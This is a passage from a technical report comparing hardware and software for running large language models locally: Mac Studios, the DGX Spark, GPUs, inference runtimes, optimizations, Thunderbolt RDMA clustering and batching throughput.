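Someone who wants to run models at home can also buy a small computer with AMD's or Nvidia's unified-memory chip, or put a graphics card in a PC. The table compares the main specifications. All the arithmetic figures are for 16-bit numbers, and those for Macs are rough estimates from Apple's published ratios.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Peak arithmetic | Price | Power |
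|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 96–512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 125–204 teraflops | $5,499 with 96 GB, $22,299 with 512 GB | under about 450 W |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 96–512 GB | 819 GB/s | 28–47 teraflops | $11,699 with 512 GB, before Apple withdrew it | under 250 W |
| Mac Studio, M4 Max | up to 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 16–26 teraflops | $5,299 with 64 GB in July 2026 | about 145 W |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | about 125 teraflops | $3,999 at launch | up to 240 W |
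| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 desktop | up to 128 GB | 256 GB/s | about 59 teraflops | about $2,000 at launch | 120 W for the chip |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | about 210 teraflops | $1,999 at launch | 575 W for the card |

The launch prices date from 2025, and the memory shortage has since raised them. The M3 Ultra's price and power come from Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*. The power limit for the M5 Ultra is an inference from a remark that Tsai quotes: Apple representatives said that one standard wall outlet can power four Mac Studios. An American outlet supplies at most about 1,800 watts, or 450 for each machine. Nvidia advertises 1,000 teraflops for the DGX Spark, but that figure applies to 4-bit numbers and counts operations that the chip skips because half the values are zero.

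The DGX Spark has at least five times the arithmetic speed of the M4 Max and half the bandwidth, so the formulas predict that it reads prompts faster and writes more slowly. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* tested this by running 4-bit copies of three models in llama.cpp on a 128 GB M4 Max, a Spark-type computer and an AMD computer.

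The Mac wrote faster than both rivals with every model, but its lead varied:

| Model | Type | Mac's decode speed relative to Nvidia | Mac's decode speed relative to AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | dense | 1.8 times | 2.26 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | mixture-of-experts | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | mixture-of-experts | about 1.25 times | not stated |

Fixed overhead per token can explain the pattern. Suppose this overhead takes the same time on the Mac and the Nvidia machine, and the Mac reads parameters twice as fast. For the Mac to be only 1.25 times as fast overall, the overhead would have to take up 60 percent of the Nvidia machine's time per token. The share would be a third for gpt-oss-120b and about a ninth for the dense Gemma. The calculation is crude, since llama.cpp uses different code on each chip, but the shares fall in the order that the number of bytes read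 per token would suggest.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b, the Mac processed prompts (prefill) more slowly than the Nvidia machine but faster than the AMD machine. With Gemma, it was as fast as the AMD machine or slightly slower.

Slow reading also increased energy use. Tom's Hardware measured how much electricity each machine needed for gpt-oss-120b to read 2,048 new tokens on top of a 32,768-token context and then write 1,024. The Mac used less than the AMD computer, but the Nvidia machine used the least because it finished reading much sooner. The Mac's M4 Max chip lacks Neural Accelerators, and the tester expected an M5 Max to be competitive with the Nvidia machine or ahead of it.

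Tom's Hardware's September test of the newer Ultra chip confirmed part of that expectation. Its *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* concluded that the Mac ran local models faster than the DGX Spark. The test machine, with 256 GB of memory and 4 TB of storage, cost $12,299, roughly three times the Spark's launch price.

A good graphics card is still faster with any model that fits in its memory. Viticci found that an RTX 5090 beat the M5 Ultra, partly because of its higher bandwidth. AppleInsider's *M5 Ultra Mac Studio's GPU keeps up with graphics cards* (2026) reports that the M5 Ultra was level with the RTX 5080, the next card down, in early benchmarks. But the RTX 5090's 32 GB memory can hold only two of the smaller models in these comparisons, and none of the large ones that fit on one Mac Studio.

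Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB, allows a comparison on a larger model. Hardware Corner ran the same 122-billion-parameter model on the card and on a laptop with an M5 Max:

| Context | M5 Max prefill | RTX Pro 6000 prefill | M5 Max decode | RTX Pro 6000 decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 881 tokens/s | 3,055 tokens/s | 65.9 tokens/s | 98.4 tokens/s |
| 16,000 tokens | 1,239 tokens/s | 2,836 tokens/s | 60.6 tokens/s | 93.7 tokens/s |
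| 32,000 tokens | 1,068 tokens/s | 2,582 tokens/s | 54.9 tokens/s | 91.3 tokens/s |

The card has about 2.9 times the laptop's bandwidth but generated text only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. At the longest context, the laptop took about 30 seconds to process the prompt, compared with 12 for the card. For one person running a model of this size, a Mac is a usable substitute for an expensive workstation card. The main difference is a longer wait before the answer begins.

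### How much the choice of program matters

The programs that run models on Macs, often called runtimes, turn each step of the model into instructions for the graphics processor. The two most important are MLX, Apple's open-source framework for machine learning, and llama.cpp, which runs on almost any computer. The Australian company Base Compute wrote a newer runtime, BaseRT, directly for Apple's graphics interface.

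Older comparisons found very large differences between programs. *Production-Grade Local LLM Inference on Apple Silicon* (Rajesh, Jodhpurkar and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen models on an M2 Ultra with 192 GB of memory, repeating each test ten times. MLX generated about 230 tokens a second, MLC-LLM about 190 and llama.cpp about 150. Ollama reached only 20 to 40, but it is built around llama.cpp, so the gap between those two probably reflects settings more than the engine. llama.cpp also slowed to about 1.2 tokens a second at 32,000 tokens of context, which later tests of other Apple chips do not show.

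By mid-2026 the leading programs were close in speed. In tests by Rathnayaka and colleagues on the M4 Pro, MLX ranged from 1 percent slower than llama.cpp to 19 percent faster at decode. BaseRT was 4 to 56 percent faster than llama.cpp, and ranged from 10 percent slower than MLX to 35 percent faster. Rathnayaka and colleagues work for the company that makes BaseRT and had a reason to choose favorable tests, but their tables also list the cases in which BaseRT was slower.

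BaseRT's advantage was largest on the tiny Qwen3-0.6B because the program mainly reduces fixed overhead. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was only 1 percent faster than MLX at decode. In prefill with that model, it was 78 percent faster on a 128-token prompt and no faster on a 2,048-token one. An owner who runs very large models with long prompts can therefore expect little speedup from switching between good programs.

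Settings can matter more than the choice of program. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, a November 2026 comparison of the M5 Ultra with the DGX Spark, concluded that bigger models need a specific combination of runtime settings. The *local ai registry*, a public dataset of test results, lists a DGX Spark that generated up to 47 tokens a second with DeepSeek V4 Flash at 3 bits. Viticci's M3 Ultra, which has three times the bandwidth, averaged 35 with the same family of model. The two tests differed in compression, context and probably model version, and the first figure is a peak while the second is an average. Even so, they show that tuning can offset a large difference in hardware.

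### Which optimizations work on Apple chips

Researchers developed most techniques for faster inference on Nvidia server chips handling many requests at once. In October 2026, Yemets and colleagues tested whether four families of these techniques help a single user on a Mac. They mainly used an M2, M2 Pro, M4 Pro and M3 Ultra, and compared them with an RTX 4090 where they could match the conditions. Most of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

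**Reusing the KV cache between turns** gave the most dependable gain. A program that keeps the cache has to read only the new text when the user sends a message, whereas it might otherwise reread the whole conversation. In a test conversation with Qwen3-4B, this cut total time by 33 percent at the third turn and 57 percent at the ninth. It avoids repeating prefill, the Mac's weaker phase, and does not change the model's answers. An agent that repeatedly adds a little to a long context should benefit even more.

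**Quantization** also speeds up decoding, though by less than it shrinks the model. On the M2 Pro, going from 16 bits to 4 made Qwen3-4B about 3.6 times smaller and raised its decode speed by a factor of 2.7, from 21 to about 57 tokens a second. MLX's own formats offered the best trade-off. QuaRot, a more elaborate method, was not worthwhile because it needs code that calculates with low-precision numbers throughout, which the Macs' software lacked.

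**Pruning the KV cache** means discarding the entries that seem least important after prefill, so the chip has less to read for each new token. It sped up requests much more on Macs than on an Nvidia RTX 4090. With a 4,096-token prompt and a 256-token answer, a method that removed three quarters of the cache made the whole request 1.61 to 1.75 times as fast on three Apple chips, but slightly slower on the RTX 4090. Four methods that removed half the cache made the request 1.36 to 1.50 times as fast on the Macs and almost no faster or slower on the RTX 4090.

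At 512 tokens of context, the best speedup was only 1.24 times, and pruning sometimes more than doubled peak memory use. LFM2.5-2.6B, a model with few attention layers, gained at most 25 percent, which suggests that newer designs with small caches benefit less. The effect of pruning on answer quality was not measured, and removing three quarters of the information a model stores about its prompt may well make answers worse.

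Rewriting low-level code brought modest gains. The team adapted three well-known Nvidia designs to Apple's graphics interface. Code for fetching experts made a mixture-of-experts model 3 to 12 percent faster on every Mac tested. A method that splits attention into parallel pieces increased speed by up to 20 percent on the M4 Pro with long contexts, but slowed the M2 by up to 3 percent because that chip was already busy enough. Faster 4-bit multiplication did not help when a Mac handled one request at a time, since MLX already used about 80 percent of the available bandwidth for that step.

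**Speculative decoding** was the main disappointment. A method that needs little compute, often a smaller model, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If several are right, the large model produces several tokens while reading its parameters only once. Developers of these methods report speedups of two to six times on server chips.

Yemets and colleagues tested six versions on an M2 Pro and an M3 Ultra, using 100 conversational prompts that averaged 1,776 tokens, with answers of about 60 tokens. None made the whole request faster. With a 4-bit model, the losses ranged from 3 to 34 percent. The DFlash results show why. On the M3 Ultra, DFlash produced about 3.6 tokens per round, including the one the large model supplies itself, yet decode speed fell from 157 to 60 tokens a second. Each round must therefore have taken more than nine times as long as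 generating one token normally.

Part of the extra time comes from how MLX handles several tokens at once. On the RTX 4090, a 4-bit multiplication for eight tokens took only 5 to 12 percent longer than for one. With MLX, it took about five times as long as for one, which removes most of the benefit of checking guesses together. The same weakness affects a Mac that serves several users at once. Improved code reduced the factor to between 4.1 and 4.5, which turned one break-even configuration into a 13 percent gain.

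Other exceptions came on an M3 Pro running a 16-bit model, where two of the methods made whole requests 9 and 15 percent faster. That chip has low bandwidth and the 16-bit model requires a lot of reading, so each pass avoided saves more time. The same reasoning may apply to much larger models. All three M5 Ultra owners in the RigBase results had switched on multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the model drafts its own guesses. The speculative-decoding tests covered no M5 chip and no model above 8 billion parameters, so their negative result is weak evidence about the models that justify buying a 512 GB machine.

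## Linking several machines to run one model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model of late 2026, needs at least four 512 GB Mac Studios. An owner can connect four with ordinary cables and run the model across them. Linking machines always adds memory, but it adds speed only if the machines work on the same token at the same time, which usually requires them to exchange results more than a hundred times per token.

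### Three ways to divide a model

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token passes through the layers in order as a vector, a list of numbers that each layer modifies. DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers, and its vector for each token has 7,168 numbers, which take up about 14 KB at 16 bits per number.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. The first machine runs the first block of layers and sends the resulting vector to the second machine, which runs the next block. With four machines, each token needs three of these transfers, plus a short message that returns the finished token to the first machine, which is very little traffic. But with a single user, only one machine works at a time during text generation. Four machines can hold a model four times as large, but they generate text no faster than one machine with enough memory would.

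Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the machines. Each machine reads only its own slice, so two machines can in principle read the active parameters in half the time. Each slice produces only part of the layer's result, so the machines have to add their parts together before continuing. They usually do this twice per layer, once after the attention step and once after the step that contains the experts. A 61-layer model therefore needs about 122 exchanges per token, each of about 14 KB.

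Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models, with each machine holding some of the experts. The program sends the vector to the machines that hold the chosen experts and collects their results, which again takes about two transfers per layer. This adds memory and some speed, but the machines share the work unevenly. DeepSeek R1 chooses 8 of 256 experts in most of its layers. If four machines held 64 experts each and the choice were random, the busiest machine would run about 3.5 of the 8 on average, compared with 2 under an even split. The other machines would wait for it, so this part of the model would run at most about 2.3 times as fast as on one machine.

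Apple's MLX and exo, the clustering program from EXO Labs, can both split a model by layers or within layers. The cluster tests described here used either MLX or exo.

### Why delay matters more than bandwidth

Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX*, a video for developers, breaks the time for an exchange into two parts:

time per exchange = fixed delay + data sent ÷ link bandwidth

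Macs exchange data fastest over Thunderbolt 5, the newest version of a cable standard also used for screens and drives. Its nominal speed is 80 gigabits a second in each direction, but the YouTuber Jeff Geerling put the real figure at 50 to 60. At 55 gigabits a second, sending 14 KB takes about 2 microseconds, but an ordinary network connection over the same cable adds a fixed delay of about 300 microseconds. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore save about 1 microsecond out of 302, while shortening the delay could save nearly all of the time.

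The table shows how the fixed delay limits a 61-layer model that is split within layers.

| Delay per exchange | Time for 122 exchanges | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 microseconds | 36.6 milliseconds | 27 tokens/s |
| 50 microseconds | 6.1 milliseconds | 164 tokens/s |
| 7 microseconds | 0.9 milliseconds | about 1,170 tokens/s |

These limits leave out the time needed to read parameters. An M3 Ultra needs about 25 milliseconds to read DeepSeek R1's active parameters at 4.5 bits, and two machines that share the work need about 13. At 300 microseconds per exchange, the pair would take 49 milliseconds per token and generate about 20 tokens a second, half the theoretical ceiling of one machine. At 50 microseconds per exchange, the pair would take 19 milliseconds per token and generate about 53 tokens a second. The delay matters little when the model is split by layers, because even four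 transfers of 300 microseconds add only 1.2 milliseconds per token.

Bandwidth matters more during prefill, when the machines process many tokens together and send the vectors for all of them at once. For a 10,000-token prompt, each exchange carries 143 megabytes and takes about 21 milliseconds, so all 122 exchanges take about 2.5 seconds. The arithmetic would take one M3 Ultra about 30 seconds. Two would split it and finish in about 17.5 seconds, including the exchanges, which is 1.7 times as fast. One M5 Ultra would need about 12 seconds, and two would finish in about 8.5, only 1.4 times as fast. Software can hide some of this delay by sending one batch of results while it calculates the next. Even so, faster chips gain less from clustering if the cables between them stay the same.

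### RDMA over Thunderbolt 5

Software causes most of the 300-microsecond delay. In an ordinary network connection, the operating system and central processor handle every message at both ends. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) avoids most of this work by letting the Thunderbolt hardware move data directly between the memories of two machines. Apple introduced it for Macs with macOS 26.2 in December 2025, and Geerling reported that it cut the delay to under 50 microseconds.

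The link's own delay may be much lower than the 50-microsecond figure, which is best read as an upper bound. Hellas' *Bonus Round I*, a blog post about a homemade equivalent for Linux, reports about 7 microseconds between two machines with the same generation of Thunderbolt controller. A forum post by leman in *macOS 26.2 adds Infiniband over Thunderbolt support* relays Mac users' reports of 5 to 9 microseconds, which are secondhand but fit the Linux measurement.

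RDMA works only between Macs with Thunderbolt 5, which excludes the basic M6 Mac mini. The Macs do not have to be the same model, so an owner can build a cluster from machines bought at different times. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Different architecture M-chip connected over RDMA for inference*, an Apple engineer confirmed that a MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro can be linked to a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra. If the machines hold equal slices of each layer, however, the slowest one limits the speed of the whole cluster.

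The linked Macs share memory only in a loose sense, though Apple advertises the result as "a vast shared memory pool". According to Apple's *TN3205*, a technical note for developers, the Mac version of RDMA supports only sending and receiving, so both machines have to take part in every transfer and neither can read the other's memory directly. Direct access would help little anyway, because the cable carries about 7 GB a second, while an M5 Ultra reads its own memory at 1,200 GB a second. Each graphics processor works on the parameters in its own machine, and only the small intermediate results travel between machines.

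Programs need another layer of software to use the link. Apple's open-source library JACCL provides this layer, including operations such as summing vectors across all machines. MLX's distributed mode and exo both use JACCL. Apple's video recommends a setting that speeds up coordination between the graphics processor, which does the calculations, and the central processor, which manages the communication. Each exchange needs both processors, so slow coordination adds a delay regardless of the cable's speed.

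llama.cpp can also run a model on several Macs, but it divides the model by layers and uses ordinary network messages instead of RDMA.

### Geerling's test of four Mac Studios

Geerling published the best-known test on 18 December 2025. Apple lent the hardware, four M3 Ultra Mac Studios that cost just under $40,000 in total. Two had 512 GB of memory and two had 256 GB, which makes 1.5 terabytes (TB). Geerling ran several large models with exo 1.0, which came out that day, and with llama.cpp. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* gives the speeds, in tokens a second:

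| Model | Program | One machine | Two machines | Four machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | exo | 19.5 | 26.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | llama.cpp | 20.4 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, 671B | exo | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1T | exo | does not fit | 21.6 | 28.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1T | llama.cpp | does not fit | 18.5 | not stated |

With exo, four machines generated text only 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as one. More importantly, linked desktop computers ran a trillion-parameter model, which is too large for any single Mac, at 28 tokens a second.

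llama.cpp slowed down on Qwen3 as Geerling added machines. Its time per token rose from 49 milliseconds on one machine to 58 on two and 66 on four. Splitting by layers should add only about a millisecond, so most of the loss probably comes from how the program manages the other machines.

*Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025), published the same day, reports a second test, in which Kimi K2 ran at 5 tokens a second over a standard Thunderbolt connection and at 25 with RDMA. Kimi K2 also has 61 layers. If both runs split the model within layers, the extra 160 milliseconds per token come to about 1.3 milliseconds for each of 122 exchanges, two per layer. The delay per exchange over an ordinary connection can thus be several times the 300 microseconds that Geerling cites.

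### Why four machines are not four times as fast

In the exo results, DeepSeek V3.1 took 47 milliseconds per token on one machine, 36 on two and 31 on four. These times closely match a fixed 25 milliseconds plus 22 milliseconds divided by the number of machines. The same formula fits Qwen3 235B if the 22 milliseconds is changed to 27.

The divisible part is close to the time an M3 Ultra needs to read the active parameters. The fixed part probably consists of work that every machine repeats, the time spent starting each step, and the exchanges between machines. It was already present on one machine, where there were no exchanges, so faster cables alone would not remove it. If the pattern held for larger clusters, adding more M3 Ultras could not raise the speed much above 40 tokens a second with either model. This is a rough estimate from a few measurements of prerelease software.

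Apple's own figures are higher. In its 2026 announcement of the M5 Mac Studio, Apple claimed that four machines run AI models up to three times as fast as one, without naming the model. In Apple's video, four M3 Ultras generated text nearly three times as fast as one with Qwen3.6-27B. That is a dense model, and Apple appears to have used the uncompressed 16-bit version. If so, one M3 Ultra has to read 54 GB per token, which takes 66 milliseconds and makes the fixed overhead comparatively small, so a threefold gain is plausible. But nearly all the models that need a cluster are compressed mixture-of-experts models, which require reading far less data per token, so a threefold gain is much less likely with them.

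Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), a research post from October, describes running Muse Spark Open on four M5 Ultras. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. At 4 bits it takes up about 493 GB, which leaves too little memory on a 512 GB machine for the rest of the work. The cluster split individual layers across the machines and generated just over 36 tokens a second with 8,192 tokens of context.

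Each token requires reading about 25 GB. The four chips could together do this 189 times a second, so the cluster reached only 19 percent of its combined ceiling. A single M5 Ultra with enough memory would have a ceiling of 47 tokens a second and would write about 24 under the planning rule of half the ceiling. The cluster was about 1.5 times as fast as that, a speedup similar to that of Geerling's cluster. It spent 28 milliseconds on each token, only about 5 of them reading parameters.

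These figures allow a rough estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 104 billion active parameters and reads about 59 GB per token at 4.5 bits. Four M5 Ultras would generate about 16 tokens a second at 19 percent of the combined ceiling, or about 29 if the fixed overhead were the same as for Muse Spark Open. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, could therefore run at a usable speed for one person on about $89,000 of Mac Studios. The evidence for M5 Ultra clusters comes from Apple, and the independent measurements used older chips.

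### Two smaller machines

*SiliconBench* includes a more controlled comparison. Zhang and colleagues linked two M4 Pro Mac minis with 64 GB each and ran an 8-bit copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which also fits on a single mini. The table gives their results for a prompt of 4,096 tokens.

| Program and method | Decode, one machine | Decode, two machines | Prefill, one machine | Prefill, two machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
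| exo, split within layers | 63.9 tokens/s | 85.1 tokens/s | 4.5 s | 2.5 s |
| MLX, split within layers | 48.0 tokens/s | 62.7 tokens/s | 5.0 s | 2.9 s |
| llama.cpp, split by layers | 39.0 tokens/s | 31.2 tokens/s | 5.6 s | not stated |

Across all prompt lengths, adding the second machine raised decode speed by 28 to 37 percent with exo and MLX but lowered it by 16 to 20 percent with llama.cpp. Prefill improved more, running about twice as fast with short prompts and 1.7 times as fast with 16,384-token prompts. The smaller gain with long prompts fits the expectation that the cables matter more as prompts get longer.

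Two machines running Apple's MLX software generated text no faster than one machine running exo, so better software increased speed as much as a second computer did. Two of the five authors work for EXO Labs, which makes exo. They published their code and results, and the gain from the second machine was almost the same with MLX, so bias is unlikely to explain the main finding. The comparison covers only two machines and one model.

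These results also show that linking machines reduces their total output when each can hold the whole model. Two separate Mac minis running exo, each with its own copy of the model, would write 128 tokens a second in total for two users, compared with 85 for one user when linked. For DeepSeek V3.1 on M3 Ultras, four separate 512 GB machines would write about 84 tokens a second in total, compared with 32.5 from Geerling's cluster. Linking is worthwhile when a model does not fit on one machine or when one user needs an answer sooner.

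### Giving each phase to a different machine

Owners can also divide the work by phase, giving each machine the phase that suits it. EXO Labs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* describes using an Nvidia DGX Spark to process the prompt and a Mac Studio to generate the answer. *NVIDIA DGX Spark Apple Mac Studio*, by the software developer Simon Willison, explains that the Spark sends the KV cache to the Mac over a 10-gigabit Ethernet cable. It sends the first layers while it is still calculating the later ones, which hides much of the transfer delay.

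For Llama 3.3 70B, the cache for a 10,000-token prompt is about 3.3 GB and takes 2.6 seconds to send. The sender makes one large transfer per layer instead of waiting for a reply at every step, so network latency hardly matters. But the Spark has to run every layer itself and has only 128 GB of memory, so one Spark cannot help with the models that someone would buy a 512 GB Mac to run. The M5 Ultra is also at least as fast at arithmetic as the Spark, so there is little reason to combine them.

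### Ports, cables and cluster size

Thunderbolt 5 has no equivalent of a network switch, the box that lets many computers share connections. To keep delays short, each Mac needs a direct cable to every other Mac, an arrangement called a full mesh. The number of cables rises quickly:

cables = machines × (machines − 1) ÷ 2

Linking four machines takes 6 cables and three ports on each machine, while linking six would take 15 cables and five ports on each. Geerling's cables cost $70 apiece, and he doubted the plugs would stay in place for long in many environments because nothing locks them.

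The alternative is a ring, in which each Mac connects to only two neighbors. Apple's technical note uses a ring for five machines with three ports each. RDMA over Thunderbolt cannot route data, so software on the machines in between has to pass messages along, which adds delay at every step. An owner can use spare ports to run two or three cables to each neighbor for more bandwidth. When the machines form a mesh, JACCL can use either pattern, sending small messages directly and large ones around a ring.

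The maximum size of a Mac Studio cluster is not entirely clear. A reader's comment under MacRumors' *New Mac Studio Can Be Clustered Together* (2026) puts the limit for a full mesh at four machines and attributes it to the number of ports. But the new Mac Studio has up to six Thunderbolt 5 ports, enough in principle for seven machines. Apple told Geerling that five ports on the M3 Ultra model work with RDMA, which would allow six machines. In another developer forum thread, *RDMA issue in using the thunderbolt port next to ethernet*, an M3 Ultra owner reported that they could not connect all six ports while an Ethernet cable was plugged in.

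By late 2025, Geerling had seen no cluster larger than four Macs, and Apple's 2026 demonstrations also use four. Four of the largest machines together have 2 TB of memory, enough for every open model in the earlier comparison at 4.5 bits per weight. A larger mesh would probably add little speed, because the fixed part of the time per token already makes up most of it with four machines.

One American wall outlet could power four M5 Ultras. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts for one running a model, so four would need about 1,200 watts. Geerling's M3 Ultras needed less, and each drew under 10 watts when idle.

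### Keeping a cluster running

Geerling's cluster was fast but unreliable. Exo sometimes failed to load a model, and he often had to restart all four machines. A scientific benchmark he ran on two of the Macs over Thunderbolt without RDMA crashed and rebooted both within minutes. He was testing prerelease software, and the developers fixed many of the faults during his tests.

UMFT's *EXO deployment on Mac Studio network with MLX RDMA over Thunderbolt 5* (2026), a project report from a medical university in Timișoara, Romania, describes trouble with the released version of exo on a cluster of four Mac Studios. When only Thunderbolt cables connected the machines, exo often failed to find all of them. The team solved this by adding an Ethernet switch for coordination and using Thunderbolt for the model's data.

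After that change, splitting by layers was stable with all three models the team tried. Splitting within layers was stable only with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B; it failed intermittently with gpt-oss-120b and worked in only some runs with gpt-oss-20b. The university settled on splitting by layers, which adds memory but no speed for a single user. The report gives no speeds. It dates from February 2026, so later versions of exo may work better. It is still useful evidence because it was not a demonstration by Apple or EXO Labs.

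Macs are harder to manage remotely than the Linux machines that fill data centers. Geerling, who maintains a popular tool for automating Macs, could not install a macOS update from the command line and had to click through it on each machine's screen. Turning on RDMA required holding down each machine's power button to start it in recovery mode. Apple's later video shows a switch in the system settings instead, but using it still requires a restart.

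Apple's technical note recommends several other changes. Owners should turn off automatic sleep, because a sleeping Mac may be unreachable over Thunderbolt. They should set each machine to restart after a power failure and log in automatically, which makes remote access easier but weakens security if other people can reach the machines. They also have to turn off a default setting that joins all Thunderbolt ports into one network, or messages can circulate endlessly around a loop of cables.

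One technically skilled person can manage these chores for four machines, but thousands of machines would require specialized staff and software. A company that replaced a data center with Macs would have to pay for both, although the cost per machine would fall with scale.

### How Thunderbolt compares with data-center links

Nvidia connects the accelerators inside a server with its own link, NVLink. On the H100 it carries 450 GB a second in each direction, about 65 times what Geerling saw from a Thunderbolt 5 cable. Switch chips let each of a server's eight H100s reach any other at full speed, and Nvidia's newer systems join 72 accelerators in one rack this way.

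NVLink's advantage over Thunderbolt is greatest in work that moves a lot of data. The 122 exchanges for a 10,000-token prompt, which take 2.5 seconds over Thunderbolt, would take about 0.04 seconds over NVLink. Accelerators can therefore split a large model many ways and keep most of their speed, even when they serve many users. For one user's decode, the gap is smaller than the difference in bandwidth, because each message is small and delay matters more.

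Macs cannot form one very large machine in the same way. A buyer with a hundred Mac Studios would have to run them as separate computers or as about 25 groups of four, each with its own complete copy of the model. The groups could divide users' requests over an ordinary network because they would not need to exchange results for every token. Their total output would depend on how many requests each group can handle at once. Whether a control rule would count the groups as one cluster depends on how it defines the connection between chips.

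## Serving many requests at once, and what each token costs

For a single user, an H100 can in principle generate text about three times as fast as an M5 Ultra Mac Studio. When serving many users at once, an H100 does the work of roughly six to eight M5 Ultras, and Nvidia's newer B200 does the work of roughly 30 to 40. Comparing single-user speeds therefore overstates what Macs could contribute if accelerators became scarce.

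The difference comes from batching, or processing several requests together. To write one user's next token, the chip fetches each active parameter from memory and uses it once. If eight users are waiting, the chip can use each parameter eight times per fetch. The eight tokens take little longer than one, so throughput, the total number of tokens per second across all users, rises almost eightfold. The gain ends when the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching.

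### The batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit

For a dense model, each step produces one token per request and takes at least as long as the slower of two jobs:

reading time = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × requests ÷ operations per second

Setting the two equal cancels the number of parameters and gives the critical batch size:

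critical batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

Below this number, an extra request adds almost no time. Above it, each extra request slows the others, and total throughput stays at its maximum of operations per second ÷ (2 × parameters), which does not depend on bandwidth.

Nvidia specifies about 990 teraflops at 16 bits and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the H100. For the M3 Ultra, Willison quotes EXO Labs' figure of 26 teraflops. Apple publishes no teraflops figure for the M5 Ultra but puts its peak AI computing power at up to 4.3 times the M3 Ultra's, which gives up to about 112 teraflops. This estimate is more direct than the earlier one of 125 to 204 teraflops, which relied on comparisons with much older chips.

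The table applies the formula to these chips. The last two columns are for Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model, at 4.5 bits per parameter.

| Chip | Critical batch at 16 bits | Critical batch at 4.5 bits | Ceiling for one user | Ceiling for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 296 | 83 | 221 tokens/s | 18,300 tokens/s |
| M5 Ultra | 93 | 26 | 79 tokens/s | 2,070 tokens/s |
| M3 Ultra | 32 | 9 | 54 tokens/s | 480 tokens/s |

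When serving many users instead of one, the H100's lead over the M5 Ultra grows from 2.8 times to almost 9 times, and its lead over the M3 Ultra grows from 4 times to 38 times.

Real chips fall short of their peak arithmetic speed. Benazir and Lin timed large matrix multiplications on an M2 Ultra, whose theoretical peak is 27 teraflops, and measured 17.4 teraflops with 8-bit parameters and 14.1 with 4-bit ones. The shortfall is partly because the chip has to convert compressed parameters back before multiplying. At 14.1 teraflops, the M2 Ultra's critical batch at 4.5 bits is about 5. The M5 Ultra's critical batch falls from 26 to about 15 at the 62 teraflops estimated earlier from owners' and reviewers' tests. H100s also run below their peak, so the ratios between chips are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

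### Long contexts and mixture-of-experts models

Requests in a batch share the model's parameters, but each has its own KV cache, so batching doesn't reduce the time spent reading the caches. With Llama 3.3 70B, a 32,000-token context needs a 10.5 GB cache, so the caches for four such requests take up more memory than the model's parameters at 4.5 bits each. An M5 Ultra could generate at most 24 tokens a second for one of these requests, 78 in total for eight, and 114 in total for any number.

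The caches also have to fit in memory, and here the Mac does better. With this model's parameters loaded, an H100 has room for three such caches, while a 512 GB Mac has room for 32 at the default memory limit. With both full, the H100 could write about 142 tokens a second and the M5 Ultra about 102. That narrows the gap in writing speed, but the Mac would still take far longer to read the prompts. Most newer models have much smaller caches, so this situation is becoming less common.

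How a program stores the caches affects how many requests it can handle at once. The software company Modular (2024) compared its server with vLLM, a widely used serving program that stores caches in small blocks. On one workload, vLLM could keep 512 requests in progress, compared with 248 for Modular's server, which used a simpler cache.

Mixture-of-experts models weaken batching in another way, because different requests use different experts. In most layers, DeepSeek R1 uses one in 32 of its experts for each token. If the choices were random, the share of experts that a batch needs would be:

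share of experts read = 1 − (31/32)^requests

Each step uses 3 percent of the model's experts when serving one request, 22 percent when serving eight and 64 percent when serving 32. The computer therefore has to read about seven times as many experts for eight requests as for one, so batching them saves very little expert reading. Batching still helps because the requests share the parameters that every token uses and the fixed overhead of each step.

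Once the batch is large enough to use nearly every expert, extra requests become almost free again. Arithmetic then becomes the limit at a much larger batch, because the chip reads all the parameters but calculates with only the active ones:

critical batch for a mixture-of-experts model = critical batch for a dense model × total parameters ÷ active parameters

For DeepSeek R1 the last ratio is 18, so the critical batch at 4.5 bits is about 475 on an M5 Ultra and 1,500 on an H100. A 512 GB Mac that holds the model has room for only about 120 requests of 10,000 tokens, even with the memory limit raised to 90 percent. A large AI company can spread the experts over many accelerators and send them requests from thousands of users, but a Mac's owner usually has far fewer users.

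### Nine serving programs on one Mac

On Macs, the measured gains from serving many requests at once are smaller than the formula allows, and many programs show no gain. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested nine programs on an M5 Pro with 64 GB of memory, sending 1, 8 or 16 requests at a time. They used 100 chat prompts of up to 3,500 tokens and 100 agent prompts of up to 8,900. All nine programs ran Qwen3-0.6B, a model so small that the programs themselves accounted for most of the memory in use.

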